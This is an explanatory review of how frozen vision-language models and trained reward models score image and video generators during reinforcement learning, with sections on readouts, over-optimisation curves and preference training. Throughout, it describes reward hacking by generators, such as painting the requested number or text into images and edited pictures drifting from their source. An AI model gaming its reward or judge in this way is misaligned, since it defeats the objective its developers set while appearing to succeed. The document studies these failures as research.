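# Frozen vision-language models and trained reward models under over-optimisation

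## What is a frozen judge, and what is over-optimisation?

Image generators, video generators and robot controllers learn most of what they can do from large collections of pictures, clips and demonstrations. This first stage teaches a model to produce outputs that resemble its data, but users also want outputs that match their requests. A picture can look like an ordinary photograph and still show three apples when the user asked for four. Developers therefore often add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a score for each and learns to produce outputs that score higher. A single training run can need tens of thousands of scores. People are too slow and expensive to supply that many, so another model usually scores the outputs.

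The judge can be one of two kinds of model. One is a general-purpose vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and is used as released. The other is a dedicated reward model, trained on human preferences or records of task success to output a score. Both make mistakes that reinforcement learning tends to exploit. The question is which kind remains more reliable under that optimisation.

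### One turn of the training loop

A text-to-image generator, called the policy in reinforcement learning, produces a batch of images for the prompt "four apples". The judge receives each image with the prompt and returns a number, the reward. An update then adjusts the generator's weights to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the loop repeats with new images. Nothing else in the loop checks whether there are four apples, so a wrong count affects training only if it changes the reward.

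Most current generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise, and a neural network removes a little of the noise at each of several dozen steps until a picture remains. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in current video systems, where a transformer denoises a compressed version of the clip and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

Most modern VLMs join an image encoder to a language model. Given a picture and a question, they assign probabilities to the possible next words of an answer. CLIP is the best-known example of an older type, which only measures how well a picture and a caption match.

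A dedicated reward model often starts as one of these VLMs. Its developers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train the model to give the preferred one a higher score r. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method for language models, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. Under this assumption, an output that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). HPSv2 and PickScore, two widely used judges of images, are CLIP models fine-tuned on human preferences.

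### What "frozen" means

In machine learning, a frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while something else trains. By that definition nearly every judge is frozen, because developers normally stop updating a dedicated reward model before using it. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way, and its "frozen visual rewards" include models built specifically to score robots. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses it for an off-the-shelf VLM that nobody trained to score anything.

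From here on, a "frozen judge" is a general-purpose VLM whose pretrained weights were never changed to make it a scorer. A dedicated reward model was trained to score, so it isn't frozen in this sense, even if its weights stay fixed afterwards.

Some systems don't fit this distinction neatly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) turns an existing VLM into a detector of visual artefacts by automatically rewriting its prompt until it separates about 200 labelled images well. The VLM's weights don't change, so the judge counts as frozen, even though labelled data shaped its prompt. A few judges do change while the generator trains. For example, *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains its reward model jointly with the generator, using reference images as positive examples and generated images as negative ones.

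Experiments that replace a dedicated reward model with a frozen judge often also change the method of extracting the score and the number of aspects of the output it covers. A difference in results may come from any of these changes.

### Scoring samples, or following the gradient

The loop's update step can use the judge in two quite different ways.

Policy-gradient methods need only the judge's score. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats denoising as a chain of decisions. At each step the generator takes the prompt and the current noisy image as input, and its "action" is the slightly cleaner image it draws next. Each draw comes from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. When the finished picture earns a high reward, the update raises the probability of every step that led to it. The judge can be a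 black box, and the paper even uses the file size of the compressed image as a reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is now a popular version. It generates a group of images for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four images for "four apples" score 0.90, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.30. Their adjusted scores, called advantages, are roughly +0.9, +1.1, −1.0 and −1.0, so training pushes towards the first two images and away from the others. If the 0.95 came from a trick, training still pushes hardest towards that image. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) extended the method to flow-matching generators, which are closely related to diffusion models and normally sample deterministically. Because GRPO learns from differences between samples, *Flow-GRPO* adds noise to each step in a way that preserves the overall distribution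 of images.

The alternative is to follow the judge's gradient. If the judge is differentiable, its gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise the score. Backpropagation carries this gradient through the image decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, found that backpropagating through every denoising step could make gradients explode. Using only the last few steps worked better, and using a single step was the most compute-efficient. Their method raised scores from an aesthetics model more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning of Black and colleagues. *Diffusion-DRF* applies the same idea to a frozen judge, passing the gradient through the VLM to the generator without changing the VLM's weights.

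This speed depends on having a differentiable reward. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that rewards from a physical simulation, for example, often provide no gradient, so developers must first train a differentiable substitute.

Gradient access may also make a judge easier to exploit, because the gradient shows directly which pixel changes raise the score, whether or not those changes are meaningful. This is still a hypothesis, which Hong and colleagues report from earlier work, but it has some indirect support. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that reward models are less robust where small changes in input move the score sharply, and Clark and colleagues saw their generators eventually collapse to very similar high-scoring images. So even if a judge holds up under policy-gradient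 training, it may not hold up under training that uses the judge's own gradients.

### The proxy and the gold standard

The reward is a proxy for the true objective, which is what the designers want. Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the judge rather than through the intended behaviour. Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true objective falls.

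Both kinds of judge can be exploited. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), scores from the trained reward model HPSv2 kept rising as image quality collapsed around step 160. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot policy received increasing reward from a frozen VLM without ever completing its task.

The standard way to measure over-optimisation comes from research on language models. Tracking the true objective throughout training would have taken an enormous number of human judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score during training.

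They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. With d as the square root of that divergence, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed one curve for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, which simply draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

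- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The constant a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly exploitation reduces it, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has infinite slope at the origin and probably fails very close to it.

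Over-optimisation set in later for larger proxies and for those trained on more data, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise noticeably more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation across training methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out the role of data more exactly in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For a proxy trained on M preference comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. The sensible budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, so each extra unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely matched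 this result. However, the theory covers only information learned from the comparisons, so it can't be used to set a budget for a frozen judge, whose knowledge comes from pretraining.

All of these experiments used text, and a gold model is only a stand-in for people. The experiments' design, optimising one score and measuring another, carries over to images and robots, though the results may not.

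Rafailov and colleagues give the two usual explanations for the hump. The first is that training drives the policy towards outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores become unreliable. The second is that the reward model has learned a spurious association, such as a link between length and quality, and the policy exploits it. A VLM's broad pretraining gives some reason to expect reliable scores on strange images, which would reduce the first problem. But the second may be worse, because nobody has trained the VLM on what a good score is, so its associations may be further from what the designers want.

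### How a small error grows

The link between a judge's errors and the trained policy's behaviour has a simple idealised form. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution π₀. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β sets the price of moving. The policy that does this best has a known formula:

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

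The formula multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β), and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. A small β means strong optimisation. Luo and colleagues use this formula to predict which robot failures training will make more common.

An invented example shows what it implies. For the prompt "four apples", suppose 20% of the untrained generator's images are correct and the judge gives them 0.90. Another 5% have the wrong number of apples with a numeral "4" painted into the scene, and the judge, swayed by the numeral, gives them 0.95. The remaining 75% are ordinary failures at 0.30. At β = 0.2 the multipliers are about 90 for correct images, 116 for painted numerals and 4.5 for other failures. Applying them and rescaling, and then repeating the sum for smaller values of β, gives these shares:

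| β | Correct | Painted "4" | Other failures | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 21% | 12% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.125 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| 0.02 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.94 | 2.09 |

The average reward rises all the way down the table, while the share of correct images climbs from 20% to about 71% and then falls almost back to where it began. The share peaks when the average reward reaches 0.90, the score of a correct image. Images become more common only while they score above the average, so after that point correct images become rarer and only the painted numerals become more common.

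Reward hacking starts well before over-optimisation. At β = 0.2 the painted numerals have already quadrupled, but the success rate shows only a large improvement because ordinary failures are falling faster than the numerals are increasing.

The judge in this example is also quite good, scoring a random correct image above a random wrong one 94% of the time. It errs on one rare kind of image, painted numerals, which it scores 0.05 higher than correct images. The ratio of painted numerals to correct images starts at 1 to 4 and grows by a factor of exp(0.05/β), which is about 1.3 at β = 0.2 and about 12 at β = 0.02. An accuracy test on the untrained generator's images would barely detect the flaw.

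Writing the requested answer into the image has a precedent. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts asking for a given number of animals, using feedback from the VLM LLaVA. The generator learned to write text resembling the number into the image, in one case "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) reports a similar result from searching for high-scoring images without any training. For a prompt requesting a clock showing 4:45, the search settled on a clock face with "4:45" written on it.

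Real training only approximates the formula. It usually stops before reaching the optimum and can produce kinds of image that the original generator almost never made. Studies disagree about what the penalty does in practice. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping early, with the gold score depending only on how far the policy had moved. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports much the same for images, where runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. But Liu and colleagues found that, with a well-chosen penalty and longer training, their generator matched the reward of the unpenalised version and kept its image quality.

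The two results may be compatible. Without a penalty, a model can drift during training in ways that don't increase the reward. A penalty discourages that drift but does not correct the judge's ranking. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues used an object detector as the source of reward. It compares the number of objects it finds with the number in the prompt, so a painted "4" would not have counted as an apple.

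## How is a reward read out of a model that was never trained to score?

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each image, but a modern VLM produces probabilities for words. Developers who use a frozen VLM as a judge therefore have to choose a procedure, called the readout, that turns its outputs into a reward. The same frozen VLM can improve a generator with one readout and make it worse with another.

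### Similarity between a picture and a caption

CLIP has two encoders. One turns the image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the prompt. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two lists. This calculation takes little compute and gives a continuous score.

CLIP also compresses a whole scene into one list of numbers, which loses much of how the scene is arranged. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by pairing one image with two captions and counting how often the correct caption scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. CLIP reached about 90% when the wrong caption added something absent from the picture. It scored 48.9% on WhatsUp, which tests positions such as "above" and "below", and 55.4% on Winoground, whose captions arrange the same things differently. Its counting was uneven, at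 57.8% on one benchmark and 82.6% on another. CLIP similarity therefore gives a generator some reward for including the right objects but almost none for placing them correctly.

### A written score

The most obvious way to get a reward from a modern VLM is to give it the image and the prompt, ask for a rating from 1 to 5, and take the digit from its reply. This needs only the text of the reply, so it works with models whose internal probabilities are hidden.

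A five-point scale has only five values, but GRPO and similar methods learn from differences in score within a group of images for one prompt. If all the images in a group get a 4, subtracting the group's mean leaves zero for each, and the generator learns nothing from that group. In *AlphaGRPO*, for example, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two images for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", one with the wrong arrangement and one with the right one. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open VLM from Alibaba, rated both on a scale of 0 to 10, and both scores were 0.848 after rescaling.

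There is a simple repair for developers who can see the VLM's probabilities. Before a VLM writes a digit, it assigns a probability to every digit it might write. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UniWorld-V2*, use those probabilities to compute an expected score:

expected score = Σ k × p(k), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

Suppose the VLM gives one image a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, and gives another image a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. The VLM would most likely write 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.3 and 4.1. Dividing the expected score by 5 gives a reward between 0 and 1.

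*UniWorld-V2* trains image-editing models, so its judge takes the original image, the edited image and the instruction. The researchers collected 800 edits and asked people which of two was better. The expected score agreed with people on 74.7% of pairs, against 60.8% for a sampled written score and 67.0% for the probability of "yes". Ties probably account for part of the gap, since tied scores can't match a human preference.

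Letting the VLM reason before scoring sharply reduced the expected score's agreement, to 63.4%, and slightly raised the written score's agreement, to 62.4%. *UniWorld-V2* attributes the drop to the VLM relying on its own written argument at the expense of small visual details. The two readouts also end up almost level, as one would expect if the reasoning has already determined the score and left little uncertainty in the digit.

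Normalising continuous scores within a group can exaggerate trivial differences. If four successful edits receive rewards of 0.96, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98, dividing their differences from the mean by the group's tiny standard deviation gives advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, as large as those for a group with real successes and failures. *UniWorld-V2* therefore discards groups with a mean reward above 0.9 and very little spread. The filter raised its score on GEdit-Bench, an editing benchmark, from 7.74 to 7.76, so the problem seems to have been minor in that setting.

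### The probability of "yes"

Another readout turns the rating into a question, such as "Does this image show four apples?". The reward is the probability that the VLM's next word is "yes", often rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to one:

reward = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Asking a VLM whether an image fits a caption can be much more accurate than using CLIP similarity. Su and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, "Is this a good image of:" followed by a caption. On their paired captions, it chose the right one 89.4% of the time, averaged over the benchmarks, against 68.2% for CLIP. When the task was to predict which of two images people preferred, however, the same VLM got only 56.6%, slightly below CLIP's 57.1%. Including the word "good" in the question was evidently not enough to make the VLM's choices reflect human taste.

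The preference test is also closer to training, where the generator produces different images for the same prompt. The caption test instead keeps the image fixed and changes the text. In training, two images of four apples may both deserve a "yes", and the reward then depends on small differences in the VLM's confidence.

The question "Does the tree partially hide the bench?" got 0.592 for the wrong image and 0.914 for the right one. The right image scored higher, which is enough for training on differences within a group, but the VLM still leaned towards "yes" for the wrong one. The comparison with the written score isn't quite fair, because the question names the detail that matters while the written score covers the whole image.

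This leaning can be stronger in other models. Huang and colleagues also tested BAGEL, an open model that both interprets and generates images. When they asked it whether a generated image had mistakes, it often approved images with obvious errors. When they said the image contained mistakes and asked it to find them, it could point to a shadow in the wrong place, so it was able to detect the error even though it hadn't reported it when asked neutrally.

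A single "yes" also has to cover everything in the prompt. A 200-word description may contain dozens of requirements, and one missing object might not change the answer much. Splitting the prompt into many questions is one way around this. In *CapRL++* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answers multiple-choice questions from the generated image alone, and the reward is the share of correct answers.

### The likelihood of the prompt

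The last readout measures how well the VLM can predict the original prompt from the generated image, without asking it for a verdict. If the prompt is "four apples" but the image shows three, the VLM gives the word "four" a lower probability than it would if the image showed four.

Let x be the image and c₁, c₂, …, c_L the prompt's tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. The reward is the average log-probability of those tokens:

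R(x, c) = (1/L) × Σ log p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, x), for t = 1 to L

The developers feed the VLM the image and the whole prompt and record the probability it gives to each token, given the correct preceding tokens (teacher forcing). Because the VLM doesn't generate any text, this takes a single forward pass, and the same image always gets the same reward.

Suppose "four apples" is two tokens and, for a correct image, the VLM gives "four" a probability of 0.5 and then "apples" 0.8. The reward is the average of log 0.5 and log 0.8, about −0.46. For an image of three apples, the probability of "four" might fall to 0.05 while "apples" stays at 0.8, because teacher forcing supplies "four" as the preceding word whatever the VLM would have written. The reward then falls to about −1.61, entirely because of the lower probability of "four".

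Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, call this reward SpectraReward. To check that it responds to the right words, they scored correct and faulty images against the same prompt. When the prompt asked for two cats and the picture had five, the likelihood fell mainly at "Two". When a chair replaced the guitar in the picture, the likelihood fell sharply at "guitar". The check used only four pairs of images for each kind of error.

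CogView, an image generator from 2021, already ranked its own samples by the likelihood of their captions. Two papers used this likelihood as a training reward in the spring of 2026. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed it inside the generator itself, and *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) computed it with a separate frozen VLM. PromptEcho puts the request "Describe this image in detail" before the prompt, whereas SpectraReward normally uses no request.

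An objection comes to mind quickly. Some phrases are easy to predict without any image, and others are hard. "Four quinces" is rarer than "four apples", so it will get a lower likelihood even from a perfect picture. For training within groups this turns out not to matter. Split the reward into two parts:

R(x, c) = b(c) + g(x, c)

Here b(c) is the average log-probability of the prompt with no image, known as the language prior, and g(x, c) is the change that the image makes. All the images in a group have the same prompt, so they all have the same b(c). Subtracting the group's mean removes it:

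R(xᵢ, c) − mean R = [b(c) + g(xᵢ, c)] − [b(c) + mean g] = g(xᵢ, c) − mean g

Shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change the standard deviation either. Four images with rewards of −1.8, −2.0, −2.6 and −2.6 have deviations of +0.45, +0.25, −0.35 and −0.35. If the prior is −3.0, subtracting it gives rewards of 1.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, with the same deviations. Huang and colleagues therefore leave the prior in. The prior would matter if developers compared rewards across prompts, for instance to drop every image below a fixed threshold.

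The likelihood can still miss a mistake when the preceding text makes a word almost certain. After "a bicycle with two", nearly any VLM will give "wheels" a high probability, whatever the picture shows. A picture with the wrong number of wheels therefore barely changes the likelihood, and subtracting the mean can't recover the missing difference.

Long prompts cause a related problem. If one wrong detail lowers the log-probability of one token by 3, it lowers the average over a 300-token caption by only 0.01. Rescaling the group's scores enlarges that difference, but it equally enlarges random variation in the other 299 tokens. SpectraReward tested normalising each token's score before averaging. The best version raised results on long prompts from 84.3 to 85.1 but lowered them on another benchmark from 89.5 to 88.4, so the method kept the plain average. Leaving out the end-of-text marker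 helped more clearly, adding a point on that second benchmark. The marker carries no information about the picture, but its low likelihood can dominate the average for a short prompt.

The reward also covers only what the prompt says. "Hot coffee" implies steam, but the VLM may easily predict those words from a picture of a cup without steam. The reward mostly doesn't measure beauty or safety. Liu and colleagues add that PromptEcho can't use a VLM's ability to reason step by step and may fail where the VLM lacks expertise, as with subtle errors in lettering. A picture with the prompt written across it should also make the prompt very easy to predict, so the method has no obvious protection against the painted numerals described earlier.

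Developers can change what the VLM has to predict. For a generator of shopping posters, PromptEcho asked the VLM to list the marketing text in the image instead of describing the image, and used the likelihood of the correct text as the reward. The share of posters with every character right rose from 68% to 75%.

### Training the same generator with different readouts

In the most direct comparison, the SpectraReward experiments, Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL with three of these readouts and tested the resulting models on two benchmarks. GenEval uses object detectors to check objects, counts, colours and positions. TIIF-Bench uses GPT-4.1 to evaluate more varied instructions, in short and long versions.

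| Reward used in training | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Written score, 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Likelihood of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Using written scores as the reward made the generator worse on all three measures. Using the probability of "yes" had little effect apart from a small gain on short instructions, while using likelihood gave large gains throughout.

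The paper doesn't name the judge for this comparison, but the bottom row matches the paper's result with BAGEL judging its own images. BAGEL was therefore probably the judge in every row, and a model that tends to approve faulty images is a poor choice for written scores and yes-or-no questions. Written scores from a stronger judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, did less harm. When Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL on them in the AlphaGRPO experiments, its GenEval score fell only to 81.7, and its score on short TIIF-Bench instructions rose to 79.1. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on written scores raised its GenEval score from 79.8 to 82.9. Written scores look like a weak reward in general, but the drop to 77.7 seems unusually large.

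PromptEcho offers a cleaner test because it names a strong judge and keeps it fixed. Liu and colleagues trained Z-Image, an open text-to-image generator, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, once using likelihood as the reward and once using written scores. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared each trained model's images with the original model's for 2,000 long captions. The model trained with likelihood won 61.5% of comparisons and lost 34.7%, a net win rate of +26.8 points. The one trained with written scores won 28.0% and lost 31.3%, a net of −3.3 points. The GenEval score, which doesn't depend on a VLM's judgment, rose from 0.75 to 0.82 with likelihood and to 0.76 with written scores.

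Their explanation is that images from one prompt often all got the same written score, which left nothing to learn from. The comparisons fit this fairly well. Gemini called 40.8% of the pairs a tie after training on written scores, against 3.8% after training on likelihood, as you'd expect if training on written scores had hardly changed the generator. But that generator's score for global image properties on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long prompts, fell from 91.6 to 78.7, which tied scores alone wouldn't have caused.

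Ties can't explain the SpectraReward table either, since the probability of "yes" is continuous and still failed to improve GenEval. Both teams give a further reason, that the VLM was pretrained to predict text from images, not to give verdicts. That seems plausible to me, but the expected score in *UniWorld-V2* is also a sort of verdict, and training an editing model with it succeeded. None of these experiments compares the expected score with likelihood on the same generator.

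Comparisons across papers are less reliable because the training algorithm also affects the scores. With the same likelihood reward from BAGEL, SpectraReward reports 85.3 on GenEval using Flow-GRPO and 89.5 using Advantage Weighted Matching, which trains the generator's denoising predictions directly and weights them by advantage. The algorithm also accounts for most of SpectraReward's lead over AlphaGRPO, whose reward combines the answers to many yes-or-no questions. AlphaGRPO's reward scored 85.0 in its original setting and 88.0 with Advantage Weighted Matching, close to the 88.3 for the likelihood reward with Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge. SpectraReward's comparison with trained reward models has the same weakness.

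All of these figures measure a generator at one point in training, so they can't show whether the true objective had already peaked or would have fallen later. SpectraReward's main runs lasted 380 steps, or about 195,000 scored images. Those runs are long enough to show that the reward is useful, but they provide little evidence of how it behaves under much heavier optimisation.

A high score on one benchmark can also mislead. When the same team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 directly on the GenEval score, the model reached 92.8 on GenEval, compared with 85.7 when trained on likelihood. On long TIIF-Bench instructions, however, it scored 75.3, compared with 84.6 for likelihood. The broad gains from likelihood are therefore better evidence for it than its GenEval result alone.

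### Does a larger judge give a better reward?

Liu and colleagues found that PromptEcho improved with the size of the VLM, and they expect the reward to keep improving as better VLMs appear. Huang and colleagues found gains up to 30 billion parameters and then a drop. Their results for BAGEL and the PromptEcho results for Z-Image are these:

| Size of Qwen3-VL judge | Generator | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | GenEval |
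|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Z-Image | 89.1 | 87.7 | 77 |
| 32B | Z-Image | 88.5 | 88.9 | 82 |
| 8B | BAGEL | 85.0 | 83.8 | 87.8 |
| 30B | BAGEL | 85.2 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| 235B | BAGEL | 84.3 | 83.4 | 86.8 |

The conclusions conflict more than the measurements do. PromptEcho tested no judge above 32 billion parameters, so its results don't contradict the drop at 235 billion. Within that range, the larger judge had a clearly higher net win rate on long captions (+26.8 points against +18.3), but the smaller judge did better on short TIIF-Bench instructions.

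Size may not fully explain that advantage. Qwen3-VL-32B also wrote the captions used as training prompts, in response to the same request for a detailed description. The 32B judge was therefore predicting text in its own style, while the 8B judge was predicting another model's. The PromptEcho team deliberately used the same model as caption writer and judge, expecting this to make the reward more accurate. The comparison doesn't show how much the 8B judge would have gained from captions of its own.

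"Size" also means different things in the two papers. The 30B and 235B models in the SpectraReward experiments are mixtures of experts, which use about 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters for any one token, while the 8B and 32B models use all of theirs. The BAGEL results get worse as the number of parameters in use rises from 3 to 8 to 22 billion. Three models with small gaps between their results can't establish a trend, but they give little support to a rule that larger judges are better.

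Huang and colleagues suggest that the largest VLMs use more of their capacity for reasoning and following instructions, while the captioning skill that likelihood depends on stops improving at a moderate size. They didn't test this directly, though one pretrained judge matched or beat its instruction-tuned version. Results in other model families were mixed. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to the 12-billion-parameter version raised the GenEval score from 83.6 to 87.5 but lowered the scores on both forms of TIIF-Bench.

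Judge size may matter more for resistance to exploitation than for benchmark scores. *UniWorld-V2* trained the editor Qwen-Image-Edit against frozen judges of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using the expected score as the reward each time. Against the 3B judge, the editor learned to make pictures that strayed from the original image, a clear case of reward hacking. The 7B judge reduced the problem. The editor's GEdit-Bench score rose from 7.54 before training to 7.66 with the 7B judge and 7.74 with the 32B judge.

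*UniWorld-V2* also found that the spread of rewards collapsed early with the two smaller judges but stayed high with the largest, and takes the collapse as a sign of hacking. The collapse alone isn't conclusive, because rewards also bunch together when every edit is good. The drifting pictures are stronger evidence, and they show that a frozen judge with a fine-grained readout can still fail early in training.

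### When the generator judges itself

In the SpectraReward experiments, BAGEL got its best GenEval result with its own image-understanding branch as the judge. In this setup, called Self-SpectraReward, BAGEL's generation branch makes an image and its understanding branch computes the likelihood of the prompt. This reached 89.5 on GenEval, compared with 88.3 when Qwen3-VL-30B was the judge and 86.8 with the 235B model. On TIIF-Bench, Self-SpectraReward was about level with the 30B judge.

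Huang and colleagues attribute this to a good match between judge and generator. The two branches share a tokenizer, a vision encoder and the same pretraining data, so the judge may be better suited to the kinds of images this generator produces. Results from a second generator, OmniGen2, gave this explanation some support. Its average over four benchmark scores rose from 79.7 to 83.7 with Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge and to 84.9 with its own 3-billion-parameter understanding branch, although the external judge was slightly ahead on two of the four.

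In the main BAGEL result, the understanding branch also received the compressed image representation that the generator works with. Without that input, the GenEval score fell to 87.8, the same as with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, and the score on short TIIF-Bench instructions fell to 83.6, below the 85.0 reached with Qwen3-VL-8B. Much of the advantage over an outside VLM therefore seems to come from access to the generator's own representation of the image.

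This judge may not be frozen. *Read It Back* describes the external VLMs as frozen but never says whether BAGEL's understanding branch stays fixed, and its notation gives both branches the same set of weights, θ. If training changes weights that the two branches share, the judge changes along with the generator. The reward could then rise because the images have improved, or because the judge now assigns the prompt a higher probability even though the images haven't improved.

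Pan and colleagues provide evidence that training can change a model's understanding branch. They trained X-Omni, another model that both interprets and generates images, using the likelihood of the prompt under its own understanding branch as the reward. They did not train it in image understanding, yet its scores on understanding tests shifted. Its score on a test of visual illusions rose from 45.6 to 50.6, while its score for answering questions about documents fell from 89.1 to 88.4. Most of the changes were small, and the researchers present the gains as a benefit of the method. But a change in either direction means that the same image may earn a different reward later in training, unless the developers score with a copy of the original model.

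This did no visible harm in the experiments. GenEval rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and results on three generation benchmarks were still improving after 12,000 steps. Those benchmarks use outside detectors and evaluators, so the gains could not have come from X-Omni's internal judge becoming more lenient.

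## What does fine-tuning into a scorer add, and what might it destroy?

A readout can only use what a VLM learned in pretraining, which includes little about which of two pictures people would choose. Fine-tuning on human choices adds that information by changing the model's weights. It may also damage the general understanding that made the VLM useful to start from, leaving a scorer that is easier to exploit. Several studies have measured the gain, but there is much less evidence of the damage, and that evidence has other possible explanations.

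### How preference pairs become a score

Training a dedicated reward model starts with a large set of comparisons. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.17 million of them, covering images from 16 generators as well as real photographs. Between 9 and 19 people judged most pairs, and the researchers trained only on pairs with very high agreement. For images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, they used choices its users had already made.

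The model then has to give each image a number. Developers usually replace the VLM's last layer, which produces word probabilities, with a small new layer known as a regression head. If h is the list of numbers inside the VLM after it has processed the image and the prompt, the simplest head computes a weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

Training adjusts w and b, and often the VLM's own weights too, to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 when the preferred image leads by two points, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the preferred image trails by two points. A pair therefore influences training most when the model ranks it wrongly.

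The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for "four apples" would leave the loss unchanged, so scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. The scorer can also learn spurious associations like those described earlier, such as scoring strong colours higher because the preferred images tended to have them.

HPSv3 is Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, with all its weights trainable and a new head that outputs a mean and a spread for each image's score. A large spread moves the predicted preference towards 50%, so a wrongly labelled pair does less harm. Predicting a mean and a spread instead of a single score raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test pairs and from 70.6% to 72.8% on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, an older dataset.

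PickScore is CLIP with both encoders fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic's 584,000 comparisons to rate the preferred image in each pair as more similar to the prompt than the other image.

VideoAlign applies the regression-head method to video. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 182,000 comparisons of clips from 12 generators and used them to train Qwen2-VL-2B. The same annotators also rated each clip from 1 to 5. Models trained on the comparisons were consistently more accurate than models trained to predict the ratings, probably because people can often tell which of two clips is better even when they would give both the same rating.

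The standard loss also has no outcome for "equally good", and the resulting model often gave clearly different scores to clips that people had called equal. In reinforcement learning, those differences would push the generator towards one of two equally good results. VideoAlign therefore uses a version of the loss that adds ties as a third outcome. At the chosen setting, this loss gives two clips with equal scores a two-thirds chance of being called a tie.

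### Keeping or giving up the text output

A fine-tuned judge can also keep its ability to produce text, as UnifiedReward does after training on image, video and visual question-answering tasks together. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose the same approach for *RewardDance*, arguing that a regression head fits poorly with a model that learned to predict words. Their judge receives two images, the prompt and written criteria. It answers whether one image is better than the other, and the reward is again the probability of "yes".

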